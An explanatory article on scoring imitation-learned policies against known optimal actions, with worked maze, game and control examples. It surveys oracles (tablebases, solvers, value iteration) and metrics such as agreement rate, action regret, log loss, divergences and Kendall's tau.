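# Comparing imitation-learned policies with known optimal actions

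## What does it mean to compare an imitator with known optimal actions?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying examples, such as an operator steering a robot arm or another program playing a game. Researchers mostly judge the result by what it achieves, such as how often the arm puts a cup in the right place. A stricter test is possible in some environments, such as a maze or a chess endgame with only a few pieces left, where a computer can work out the best action in every possible situation. Each action the learned program takes can then be compared with the best one.

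How informative it is to compare an imitator with known optimal actions depends on how "optimal" is defined and which situations are tested. A nine-cell maze is enough to make both precise.

### A maze small enough to solve

A walker starts in cell G and has to reach cell C. Neighbouring cells connect, except that a wall separates E from F.

| A: −2 | B: −1 | C (goal): 0 |
|---|---|---|
| D: −3 | E: −2 | F: −1 |
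| G (start): −4 | H: −3 | I: −2 |

The *state* is everything that matters for what can happen next, which here is the cell where the walker stands. In each state the walker chooses one of four *actions*: up, down, left or right. The *transitions* are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action. A move leads to the neighbouring cell, but a move into a wall or the outer edge leaves the walker in place and still uses a turn. After every action the walker receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress. In this maze it is −1 per action until the walker reaches C, so the shortest route earns the highest total. The *horizon* is the maximum number of actions, say ten.

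A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Go up if the way is open, otherwise go right" is a policy, and as it happens a perfect one in this maze. Showing that it is perfect takes two quantities. V*(s), the optimal value of state s, is the highest total reward that any policy can expect to collect from s onwards; these are the numbers in the cells. Q*(s,a) is the expected total for taking action a in state s once and acting optimally ever after. Each follows from the other:

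Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · V*(s′)

V*(s) = the maximum of Q*(s,a) over all actions a

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. The maze is deterministic, so only one term of the sum is nonzero. Going up from G gives a reward of −1 and leads to D, which is three moves from the goal, so Q*(G,up) = −1 − 3 = −4. Going right also has a value of −4. Going left hits the edge and leaves the agent in G, four moves from the goal, so Q*(G,left) = −1 − 4 = −5. Anyone who knows all the states, the transitions and the goal can do this calculation for every cell, and an environment that permits it is called *fully characterised*.

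The *optimal action set* of a state contains every action with the highest Q*. In G it is {up, right}, and in E, where the wall blocks the way right, it is {up}. The *action regret*, V*(s) − Q*(s,a), is the value lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Bumping into a wall has a regret of 1, and a step away from the goal has a regret of 2 because the walker needs another step to return.

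*Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) calls the same quantity the "suboptimality gap", and there too the optimal actions are exactly those with a gap of zero. The paper also shows that the total reward a policy loses against the best possible play equals, on average, the sum of the regrets of the actions it took. For example, a walker who bumps into a wall once (a regret of 1) and steps back once (a regret of 2) needs seven moves instead of four. The sum covers only the states the policy itself reaches, and regrets measured in other states need not add up to the reward it loses.

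The definitions also include an index for the time step, because which actions are optimal can depend on how many turns remain. In the maze, the goal is out of reach from G with three turns left. Every action then leads to a total of −3, so all four belong to the optimal action set.

### Learning from what the expert did

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as the search for a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the *expert*. The expert supplies data, most often pairs of a state and the action taken in it. The learner normally sees no reward. The learned policy is the *imitator*.

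The plainest form is *behaviour cloning*, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as learning a direct mapping from states to actions without modelling the reward. One collects demonstrations, picks a model such as a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and picks a loss function ℓ that grows with the difference between the model's output and the recorded action. Training then looks for the θ that makes the total loss smallest:

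minimise Σ ℓ(a, π_θ(s)), summed over all recorded pairs (s,a)

This is ordinary supervised learning, the method that also trains programs to label photographs. The label attached to each state is the demonstrated action.

Suppose a person has walked the maze once, going up to D, right to E, right again into the wall, up to B, and right to C. The record holds five state-action pairs, and E appears twice with different actions. The usual loss for discrete choices is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded action, and the best fit under that loss reproduces the frequencies in the record. The clone therefore bumps into the wall on half its turns in E, even though the training worked as intended. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the correct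 action can be read off the data, which was not true when the person walked into the wall.

### Demonstrator, expert and oracle

Published work compares imitators with three kinds of reference and does not always distinguish them. One is the *recorded action*, which is what a particular demonstrator did in a particular state. An imitator can depart from the record above without loss by going right from G, and it wastes a turn if it copies the recorded bump in E. In robot manipulation, *WorldToken* (2026) points out that a recorded action may be only one of several valid approaches, timings or recovery paths. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call such a label "hard" because the imitator learns which action the expert selected, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

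A strong expert is more useful than a recording if one can consult it at will. A chess engine can propose a move in any position, including positions that no demonstration contains. But even a strong engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, and then it is hard to call the lower-rated move a mistake. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) wanted to label millions of human chess moves as errors or non-errors, and they decided against using engines for this reason.

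They used *tablebases* instead, tables that list the outcome under perfect play for every position with at most a given number of pieces, six in their case. With a tablebase the definition of an error becomes exact: a move is an error if and only if it worsens the outcome the player could have forced, for example from a win to a draw. A tablebase is an *oracle*, a procedure that returns the optimal action or actions, and often their exact values, for any state one gives it. (Its compilers work backwards from finished games.)

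Even with a perfect oracle, which actions are optimal depends on the objective. If only win, draw and loss count, a move that wins in five turns and a move that wins in thirty are equally optimal. No move in a lost position can be an error, so Anderson and colleagues left lost positions out of their data. The same is true of the walker in G with three turns left. Including many such states in a test would raise the agreement rate, because every action in them counts as optimal.

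In imitation learning, "expert" usually means whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations, optimal or not. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) propose reserving the word for policies known to be optimal and calling the rest "teachers". Their concern about confusing the two is sound. In their example, optimal play earns 100 points and the teacher earns 75. An imitator that also earns 75 gets a perfect score relative to its teacher but is still 25 points below optimal.

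The two surveys also disagree about what an imitator is for. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis hold that its main objective is to replicate the expert's behaviour, and that it is not normally meant to find better strategies. Gavenski and colleagues argue that the ultimate goal is to accomplish the task using the teacher's data, and that copying actions is only a means to that goal. The right reference depends on which of these one wants. For a faithful copy, such as a model of how people really play chess, the proper standard is the recorded actions, including the mistakes. An oracle measures competence instead, so an exact copy of the walker above will lose marks in E because the demonstration was wrong. For the same reason, an oracle can grade any policy, including one that learned through self-play without demonstrations.

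### Two ways to measure, two ways to test

The simplest score that uses an oracle is the *agreement rate*, the share of tested states in which the policy picks an action that is optimal according to the oracle. It is a *behaviour metric*, which measures the actions or paths a policy chooses. An *outcome metric* measures what the policy achieves, such as its success rate or total reward.

The clone from the maze shows how much success rate and agreement with optimal actions can differ. It fails to reach C within ten turns only if it bumps into the wall seven times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 128, so its success rate is above 99%. Yet in E it picks the optimal action half the time. *RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark for robot manipulation, likewise separates behavioural from outcome metrics, because when two policies succeed about equally often, a yes-or-no result cannot distinguish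 how well they carried out the task. These labels are not standard. Gavenski and colleagues, for instance, class reward and success rate as "behaviour metrics".

Tests also differ in whether the policy's actions take effect. In *open-loop evaluation* they do not. *IronMind* (2026), a paper on dexterous robot hands, describes it as scoring a predicted sequence of actions against the observed scene without executing it. In the maze, we would show the imitator the five recorded states (G, D, E, E again and B) and compare the action it chooses in each with the label, without moving the walker.

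In *closed-loop evaluation*, we start the imitator in G and carry out each action it chooses, so each action determines the next state it meets. One such run is a *rollout*. If the imitator first goes right, it reaches H, a cell that is not in the record. Its action there may determine the rollout's outcome, but the open-loop score does not include it. This mismatch is inherent in behaviour cloning. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) notes that the policy is scored on states from the demonstrations but deployed on states that its own actions bring about, where errors can compound.

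Gavenski and colleagues describe a small grid in which a rollout fails even though every action in it appears in the recorded data. In one square, the most common recorded action is to move left, which accounts for four in ten. In the square to its left, six in ten recorded actions move right. A policy that always takes the most common action moves back and forth between the two squares forever, switching between routes and never completing one.

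Measuring success requires a closed loop, because an agent has to try to reach the goal. Agreement with an oracle can be measured with or without a closed loop: on the recorded states, along the imitator's rollouts, or, in a maze this small, on all eight cells that call for a decision. The same policy may get a different agreement rate each time, because each procedure implies a different *state distribution*, which is how often each state counts in the average.

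### Why most benchmarks stop at reward and success

Most imitation benchmarks have no known optimal actions to compare an imitator with. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, call it "virtually impossible" to define the optimal action in most states of the popular test environments, by which they mean MuJoCo tasks and Atari video games. In the physics engine MuJoCo, simulated bodies such as the one-legged Hopper move continuously in many dimensions towards goals that nobody has stated explicitly. In Atari games, researchers may not even have access to the full internal state.

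Measuring reward or success requires much less information than comparing actions with known optimal ones. The environment already returns the reward, and robot-manipulation benchmarks determine success using goal predicates, which are conditions such as "the cup is on the shelf" that a program can check (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). Success rate is therefore a common measure for cloned policies, as *Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes.

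Gavenski and colleagues list the conditions needed to verify that a set of demonstrations is optimal: finite sets of states and actions, full observability, and demonstrations that cover every state. They acknowledge that real applications often have to relax one or more of these conditions. The coverage condition applies only to people who rely on demonstrations. Much of an oracle's appeal is that it can compute the optimal action for a state that no demonstrator visited.

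Habit probably plays a part as well. Gavenski and Rodrigues built a maze environment, Labyrinth, so that the optimal action is available in every state, but they still compare imitation methods in it by average reward and success ratio.

When optimal actions are available, how useful they are for evaluating a policy depends on two questions. The first is what agreement with an oracle reveals about the policy that its reward and success rate do not. The second is what agreement cannot show about whether the policy will reach its goal once its own actions determine the states it encounters, or whether it will still perform well when those states change.

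## Where do optimal-action labels come from, and how exact are they?

Anyone who has V* for every state can compute Q* for every action and pick the best ones, so most oracles are essentially tables of values. The methods for computing these tables differ in which environments they can handle and how exact the results are.

### From breadth-first search to value iteration

In the nine-cell maze, *breadth-first search* finds every cell's distance from the goal, C, in a single pass. C gets distance 0. The cells one move away, B and F, get 1. Their unnumbered neighbours, A, E and I, get 2; then D and H get 3, and G gets 4. The values in the maze table are the negatives of these distances, and any move to a cell with a lower distance is optimal. The search relies on every move counting equally toward the distance and having a predictable result.

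Suppose the floor between B and C is slippery and there is no limit on the number of moves. Moving right from B works half the time and otherwise leaves the walker in B. B no longer has a single distance from the goal, so we need *value iteration*. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, such as 0. Each sweep puts the current guesses in place of V* in the equation for Q*, and the highest result in each state becomes its new guess.

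| After sweep | B | D | H | G | Best actions in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | all four |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 | all four |
| 3 | −1.75 | −3 | −3 | −3 | all four |
| 4 | −1.875 | −3.5 | −3 | −4 | right |
| limit | −2 | −4 | −3 | −4 | right |

B's value approaches −2, since the walker needs two tries on average, and the error halves with each sweep but never reaches zero. Going up from G was as good as going right in the original maze, but with the slippery floor it has a regret of 1. Someone who stopped after three sweeps would have labelled all four actions as optimal. Stopping early does no harm where one action is clearly best, but the resulting values cannot be used to rank two actions that differ by less than the remaining error.

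*Probabilistic model checkers* such as PRISM and Storm automate calculations of this kind. The user specifies the states, the transition probabilities and the quantity to compute. The program computes it and can return a policy that attains it. If the quantity is the smallest expected number of moves to C, only going right is optimal in G. If it is the highest probability of reaching C eventually, every action in G is optimal, because the walker can recover from any of them. A program that stops when the values barely change between sweeps may still be far from the true value if convergence is slow. Some checkers offer interval iteration, which bounds the error by approaching the true value from above and below.

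### Working backwards from finished games

In a two-player game, the value of a position depends on the opponent's best reply. *Retrograde analysis* starts with finished positions and works backwards using two rules. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. If positions can repeat, those that never get a label are draws.

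The game of Chomp is small enough to do by hand. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a 2×2 board:

- With only the top-left square remaining, the player to move loses.
- With two squares remaining, the player to move takes the other one and wins.
- With three squares remaining (all but the bottom right), both safe moves leave two squares, so the player to move loses.
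- With all four squares, taking the bottom-right one leaves the losing three. It is the only winning move, since the other two safe moves leave two squares.

The same procedure, on a much larger scale, produced chess tablebases and the tables in *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (van Rijn and Vis, 2016) for a Chinese board game in which animals capture one another. The Dou Shou Qi tables cover about 160,000 positions with two pieces, 54 million with three and 9.7 billion with four. This growth explains why tablebases stop at a handful of pieces. The tables also contain wins that no player would find unaided, such as the longest forced win with four pieces, which takes 117 moves.

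For each position, van Rijn and Vis store the value, the number of moves needed to reach it, and one best move. Scoring an imitator against that one move would count equally good alternatives as mistakes. An evaluator can avoid this by looking up the position after each legal move and keeping all the best moves.

A table can also be exact for slightly different rules from the ones people play by. Anderson and colleagues note that two drawing rules, for repeated positions and for fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, complicate the use of chess tablebases. They judged the effect negligible for their data, but it might matter in a test set of very long endgames.

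### Solvers, and what "solved" covers

A *solver* computes the value of a position on request, without a stored table of all positions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses two solvers to grade agents that learned by playing against themselves. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, and a solver by Pascal Pons evaluates any of them in under a second. It uses alpha-beta search, which looks ahead to the end of the game but skips moves that cannot change the result. Hex on a 7×7 board has roughly 10²² positions. Its solver, MoHex, needs knowledge specific to Hex and takes up to a minute for most positions. Because solving takes time, the paper evaluates only 445 positions in Hex, compared with 3,000 in Connect Four.

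People call a game "solved" on the strength of quite different results. Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, distinguishes four levels and introduces the third of them:

| Level | What the solution provides |
|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The value of the starting position, possibly without a way to achieve it |
| Weak | That value and a strategy that guarantees it |
| Semi-strong | Exact values wherever play can lead if one side always plays a designated best move |
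| Strong | Values and optimal moves for every position that legal play can reach |

A weak solution is a poor source of optimal-action labels. If the starting position is a draw, a strategy that always draws is a valid weak solution even if it misses a win after the opponent blunders, and its moves in such positions would be wrong labels.

A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise when one player, either the first or the second, always makes the designated best move and the other plays any move. A fixed tie-breaking rule ensures that each position has only one designated move. In Connect Four, Takizawa found that the full set of positions is 9,074 times as large as the set covered by this solution.

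An imitator fits the role of the player who may make any legal move. Each of those moves leads to a position with an exact value, so on each of the imitator's turns an evaluator can find every optimal action and calculate the regret of the others, however badly the imitator plays. On the other player's turns, the solution guarantees only that the designated move is optimal, and may not identify other moves that are equally good. Positions from other sources, such as recorded human games, may be outside the solved region.

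### Starting from the answer

All of these methods compute what is optimal in a given environment, which is rarely feasible when states and actions are continuous, as in robot control. With *converse optimality*, one chooses a value function first and then constructs an environment in which it is optimal. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) generates control tasks this way. The tasks use costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better.

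In the one-dimensional version of their construction, the state s is the distance from a target. Each step costs ½s² for being off target plus a² for the control action a, and the next state is f(s) + a. We want to find f such that V*(s) = s². The best action minimises a² + (f(s) + a)², which gives a = −f(s)/2 and a minimum of ½f(s)². For V* to be correct we need s² = ½s² + ½f(s)², so f(s) must be s or −s. If f(s) = s, the optimal policy is a = −s/2, which halves the distance at every step. Either sign works. In higher dimensions, the choice of sign becomes a choice of rotation or reflection that can vary with the state, and Ouerdane and colleagues use it to make the dynamics nonlinear without changing the optimum.

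They certify each task using the *Bellman residual*:

R(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Here c is the cost of a step, E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state, and γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight (it is 1 in the example). V and a policy are optimal if, in every state, the residual is zero for the policy's action and not negative for any other action. In the example the residual is 2(a + s/2)², which is zero for a = −s/2 and positive otherwise. The second condition is essential because any policy satisfies the first when paired with its own value function. When V is the optimal value function, the residual of an action is its action regret, measured in costs.

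The learning program never sees V* or the optimal policy, which serve only to grade the result. One measure is the *policy error*, the average squared distance between the learned action and the optimal one. Another is the *optimality gap*, the extra cost of a rollout relative to the optimal cost:

gap = (cost of the first T steps + γᵀ · V*(s_T) − V*(s_0)) / |V*(s_0)|

The term V*(s_T) accounts for the value of the state the policy ends in, so that a short rollout does not make a bad policy look better. On average, the numerator equals the discounted sum of the action regrets in the rollout, just as the regrets in the maze add up to the reward lost.

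The benchmark also reports a "regret", which differs from action regret. The formula subtracts the immediate cost of the optimal action from that of the learned action in the same state, then sums the differences. In our example, a controller that never acts stays at s = 1 and incurs a cost of ½ per step. The optimal action there would cost ¾, so the controller's regret is negative even though its total cost grows without limit. Its optimality gap rises by ½ with every step, as it should. For one set of experiments, the benchmark equates regret with the total excess cost over the optimum, which is a more sensible quantity but does not follow from the formula.

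Ouerdane and colleagues tested policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from reward instead of demonstrations. On a simulated vehicle with delayed controls, the best of five algorithms incurred an average extra cost of about 16 times the optimal cost, although the paper describes it as near the optimum. The worst algorithm's extra cost was about 14,600 times the optimal cost. An ordinary benchmark, without a known optimum, would have given only the ranking.

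Some of their tasks hide part of the state from the learner. Comparing such a learner with an optimum that uses the full state would be unfair, so the authors split the difference in two:

J(π) − J_full = [J(π) − J_out] + [J_out − J_full]

J(π) is the cost of the learned policy, J_out is the lowest cost achievable from the observations alone, and J_full is the lowest cost achievable with the full state. Better learning can reduce the first bracket but not the second, the *information penalty*. To make J_out computable, the paper builds the task around an *information state*, a summary of the history that contains everything relevant to the decision. This makes the tasks somewhat artificial. In the basic version, the learner observes the random disturbance itself, which the paper acknowledges is not physically natural.

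The same reversal works for games. Boige and colleagues also tested their agents on "F-Games", random game trees whose values are assigned first. If a position is worth v to the player to move, one successor is worth exactly −v to the opponent and all the others at least −v, so the best moves are known without any search.

### Optimal for which objective?

The two solvers that Boige and colleagues used return different information. MoHex, which they call a "weak oracle", returns only who wins. The Connect Four solver, which they call a "strong oracle", also returns how many moves remain, so it ranks a quick win above a slow one and a slow loss above a quick one. These terms are unrelated to weakly and strongly solved games.

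An agreement rate can change considerably depending on whether the labels account for how quickly a game is won or lost. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) includes a Connect Four game that an agent played against itself, with Pons's solver's evaluation of each move. Eight of the 39 moves count as errors. Three of these leave the outcome unchanged, because one only delays a forced win and two only lose faster in positions that were already lost. If only win, draw and loss counted, the game would contain five errors, and the agreement rate would rise from 79% to 87%.

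Kong and colleagues use a different convention for Chomp. Their oracle accepts any winning move, however long the win takes, and does not label lost positions. Their agreement rates for the two games are therefore not directly comparable.

Othello raises a similar issue. The player with more discs at the end wins, but Takizawa points out that playing to win and playing for the largest margin are effectively different games, and their optimal moves may differ. All of these oracles also assume a perfect opponent. Anderson and colleagues describe two moves that both draw with best play, one of which gives the opponent a much harder problem. That move is better against a fallible opponent, but a tablebase gives both the same value.

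### When the oracle is only a strong player

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so researchers usually use an engine such as Stockfish instead. Stockfish searches a limited number of moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. It plays far better than any human, but the error in its choice has no known bound, and a deeper search may produce a different move. Anderson and colleagues warn that engine labels also mix the player's mistakes with peculiarities of the engine.

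It is hard to measure how often Stockfish's labels are wrong, because there is usually no exact solution to compare them with. Connect Four, a smaller game with an exact solver, gives some idea of the problem. On 56 positions reached by random moves, the standard self-play agent of Kong and colleagues chose a move that the solver rated best in only 33, so it would have been a bad source of labels for those positions. Some of the other moves may only have been slower wins, and the agent is a small research system, so the figure should not be applied to Stockfish.

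Even a close approximation to an exact table can contain errors. Van Rijn and Vis condensed parts of their two-piece table into decision trees, which are short sequences of questions about a position, and one tree got 16 positions wrong. They could count the errors only because they had the full table. The closest check for a chess engine is to compare its labels with an endgame tablebase, but the error rate measured there may not hold with more pieces on the board.

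### Checks before using the labels

An exact method still gives wrong labels if the program has a bug or an assumption fails. Ouerdane and colleagues provide an example. One of the five configurations in their experiments with kinked value functions fails their own certificate: a quantity that has to be at least 1.9 is only 1.428. The text excludes that configuration, but the caption of the results table still includes it among the certified ones. An evaluator can run four checks:

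1. Compute the Bellman residual for every action, including those that the oracle rejects, and in every state if possible. In continuous environments one can test only a grid of states, which guarantees nothing about the states in between. Small residuals can also add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error in the values can be up to 100 times the largest residual.
2. Replay the optimal paths. Following the labels from G in the original maze should take exactly four moves. In the one-dimensional example, the costs from s = 1 are ¾, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, and they should add up to V*(1) = 1. In a random environment, the average over many runs should approach V*.
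3. Test symmetry. A Connect Four position and its mirror image must have the same value, and their best moves must mirror each other.
4. Make sure that the oracle returns all ties. A position that is its own mirror image is a good test, because if the column to the left of the centre is optimal, so is the one to the right. When the values come from an iterative method, the comparison needs a tolerance larger than the numerical error, or rounding will split genuine ties. The tolerance should also be smaller than any real difference in value, or the oracle will accept actions that are slightly worse.

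## Which metrics describe behaviour, and what does each leave out?

Even a policy that makes no mistakes can get a bad score if the metric does not suit the task. For example, suppose a walker in an open 5×5 grid starts in the top-left corner, has to reach the bottom-right corner, and gets a reward of −1 per move. There are 70 shortest paths, each with four moves down and four to the right in some order. Until the walker reaches the bottom row or the right-hand column, both directions are optimal.

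Suppose the expert goes down and then right along the bottom row, while the imitator goes right to the edge and then down.

### Counting matches

The simplest metric compares the policy with one label per state:

single-label agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[π(s) = a_s]

N is the number of tested states, a_s is the label, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. We test the imitator in the eight cells where the expert acted. In the left column, the expert went down but the imitator goes right. In the bottom row, both go right. The imitator scores 4 out of 8, although it would reach the goal by a shortest path from all eight cells.

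The agreement rate proper uses the optimal action set A*(s) instead:

set agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[π(s) ∈ A*(s)]

Now the score is 8 out of 8. For a policy that gives probabilities, one can replace the 1 or 0 with the total probability it assigns to the optimal actions.

Single labels are common even when the labeller could provide more information. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained neural networks on chess positions labelled by Stockfish, whose choices are strong but not proven optimal. When several moves tie for best, they pick one arbitrarily as the label. Their "action accuracy" is the share of test positions in which the network picks that move, so it is a lower bound on how often the network picks any of Stockfish's top moves.

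One weakness of set agreement is that ties make it easier to score well by luck. On the expert's path, a policy that picks one of the four directions at random agrees with the single label 25% of the time but with the optimal set 37.5% of the time. A test set full of ties inflates every policy's score, so it helps to also report a random policy's score.

A more serious problem is that values may not reflect progress towards a win. Ruoss and colleagues assigned every position with a forced win a value of 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five scored the same. Their network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, which risked a draw or even a loss. If the optimal set comes from these values, every move made while switching plans counts as correct. Values that include the number of moves to the win would show the delay.

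### Weighing mistakes by their cost

Agreement treats all mistakes alike. Action regret does not, and one can average it or take the maximum:

mean regret = (1/N) Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,π(s))]

worst regret = the maximum of V*(s) − Q*(s,π(s)) over the tested states

Suppose policies A and B each make a mistake in 2 of 10 states, so both have a set agreement of 80%. A loses 0.01 per mistake and B loses 0.5. A's mean regret is 2 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.002, and B's is 2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.1, fifty times as much. Policy C makes only one mistake but loses 1 on it. C has higher agreement than B (90% against 80%) and the same mean regret (0.1), but its worst regret is twice as large (1 against 0.5).

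The worst regret in a test doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, and it depends heavily on which states are tested. It cannot exceed the maximum over all states, but it may fall below it.

How bad a single mistake can be is partly a property of the environment. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a *recoverability parameter*:

μ = the maximum of Q^E(s,π_E(s)) − Q^E(s,a) over all states, actions and time steps

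π_E is the expert's policy, and Q^E is the value of taking an action once and then following the expert. μ measures regret relative to the expert, who need not be optimal. In the open grid, with an expert who always takes a shortest path, μ is 2 because a step away uses one move and the step back uses another. The regrets along a rollout add up to the reward lost, so an imitator that departs from the expert three times can lose at most six moves.

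Unlike agreement, regret requires the oracle to provide the values of inferior actions as well as optimal ones. Regret is measured in the units of the task, so a mean regret of 0.1 is large if the values are winning probabilities and negligible if they are numbers of moves in a long maze. It also assumes optimal play after the chosen action, so it leaves out whether the imitator could play well enough afterwards to benefit from that action.

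### When the expert randomises

An expert may choose at random between equally good actions. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) builds such experts for an open 20×20 grid that the agent crosses from corner to corner. Each expert goes right with a fixed probability and otherwise down, except at the border, where only one action is optimal. All of the experts are optimal, but their paths spread over the grid differently.

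Suppose the expert goes right 70% of the time. The usual measure of accuracy, the share of recorded actions that the imitator reproduces, then favours the wrong imitator:

| Imitator's probability of going right | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | infinite |
| 0.99 | 69.6% | 1.39 |
| 0.7 (exact copy) | 58% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 |

If the expert goes right 70% of the time and down 30%, a policy with the same probabilities matches the expert's action only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A policy that always goes right is more accurate, at 70%, though it poorly describes what the expert does. If the expert goes right and down equally often, every mix of the two has an accuracy of 50%, so accuracy can't be used to distinguish between them.

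The last column solves this problem. It shows the *log loss*, the usual training loss for discrete choices, here averaged over test states in which a_s is the recorded action:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ ln π(a_s|s)

Expected log loss is lowest when the imitator's probabilities equal the expert's. Foster and colleagues show that minimising log loss amounts to estimating the probabilities of the expert's whole trajectories, even when the expert randomises.

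But a log loss is hard to interpret by itself. In the example, 0.61 is the best possible result. At the border, where the expert always takes the same action, 0.61 would mean that the imitator gives that action a probability of only 54%. The unavoidable part of the loss is the *entropy* of the expert's choice. Subtracting it leaves the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ π_E(a|s) · ln(π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)), which is zero for an exact copy. Computing it requires the expert's probabilities, which a single demonstration does not provide.

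Matching the expert exactly may also be the wrong goal. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that follows a good policy most of the time and otherwise draws its actions from a noise distribution. If the expert makes a bad move 10% of the time, the policy with the lowest expected log loss does too, and it gets through eight moves without one in only 43% of runs. Sriraman and colleagues therefore compare the learned policy with the expert as it would be without the noise. In this example, always playing the imitator's most probable action would remove the bad moves, so the result depends on whether the evaluator samples from the imitator or takes its top choice.

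The best replacement for accuracy depends on the purpose. Log loss or the Kullback-Leibler divergence is suitable for a model of how people play. Set agreement and regret are better for measuring competence, since any mix of moving right and moving down gets a perfect score on both.

### Distances between action distributions

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to an action that the expert sometimes takes. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

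JSD(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a prompted language model with an optimal policy in grid worlds. Where several actions are optimal, that policy gives them equal probabilities.

This convention affects the score because the divergence reflects both mistakes and an uneven choice between good actions. Our right-first imitator is perfect, but in every cell with a tie its divergence from the even split is 0.31. A policy that goes right 45% of the time, down 45% and left 10% has a divergence of only 0.05, although every step left takes it away from the goal or into the edge.

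Arghal and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from how often it took each action in ten runs on every grid. They could not use the probabilities the model computes, because once it has finished reasoning in words, it puts almost all the probability on one action. With so few runs, a state may be visited just once, and the estimate then assigns all the probability to the action taken there. If that state has two optimal actions, the estimated divergence is 0.31 or more, even if the model would choose each equally often over many runs.

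They also report the *expected calibration error*, which groups the model's choices by their estimated probability and compares each group's average probability with the share of its choices that are optimal. An even split does badly on this metric. A policy that goes right half the time and down half the time has an error of 0.5, because it gives each action a probability of 0.5 while 100% of its choices are optimal. A policy that always goes right has an error of zero, because it gives that optimal action a probability of 1.

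Theoretical work often uses the *squared Hellinger distance*:

H²(P,Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

Foster and colleagues define the squared Hellinger distance so that it ranges from 0 to 2. Sriraman and colleagues halve it. The distance between a policy that always takes the right action and one that splits evenly between the right action and a wrong one is 0.59 under Foster's definition and 0.29 under Sriraman's. Like the other distances in this group, it leaves out how much the differing actions hurt performance.

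### Ranking all the actions

Agreement considers only the action at the top. *Kendall's tau* compares the policy's entire ranking of the actions with the oracle's:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, with special treatment for ties. Suppose the true order of four moves is a, b, c, d. A policy that ranks them b, a, c, d has five of the six pairs in the right order and a tau of 0.67, but it plays the wrong move. Ranking them a, d, c, b lowers tau to 0, even though the policy then plays the right move. Tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top, and it doesn't measure how far apart the values are.

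Kendall's tau adds information about how a policy ranks the alternatives. In the experiments of Ruoss and colleagues, a network that cloned the engine's top move and one that predicted the values of positions had similar action accuracy (56.7% and 58.5%), but their taus were 0.12 and 0.22. The clone probably ranked the other moves poorly because its labels contained nothing about their order.

### When the mistakes happen

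An average over states also discards their order. Kong and colleagues record three numbers for every game their self-play agents played: the *match rate*, which is set agreement along the game; the *longest chain* of consecutive optimal moves; and the *first mistake*. Two ten-step traces with eight correct actions each show how these can differ:

| | Steps 1 to 10 | Match rate | First mistake | Longest chain |
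|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 80% | step 1 | 8 |
| Trace B | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 80% | step 5 | 4 |

B's first mistake comes later, but A has the longer chain of correct moves. If the opening decides the game, B's later first mistake matters more, because A's eight correct moves may all come in a lost position. If each mistake only wastes a turn, the two traces are equally good. Kong and colleagues' Connect Four results also show that one measure can change without the other. Adding oracle labels to the training delayed the average first mistake by more than four moves but left the average longest chain at 17.

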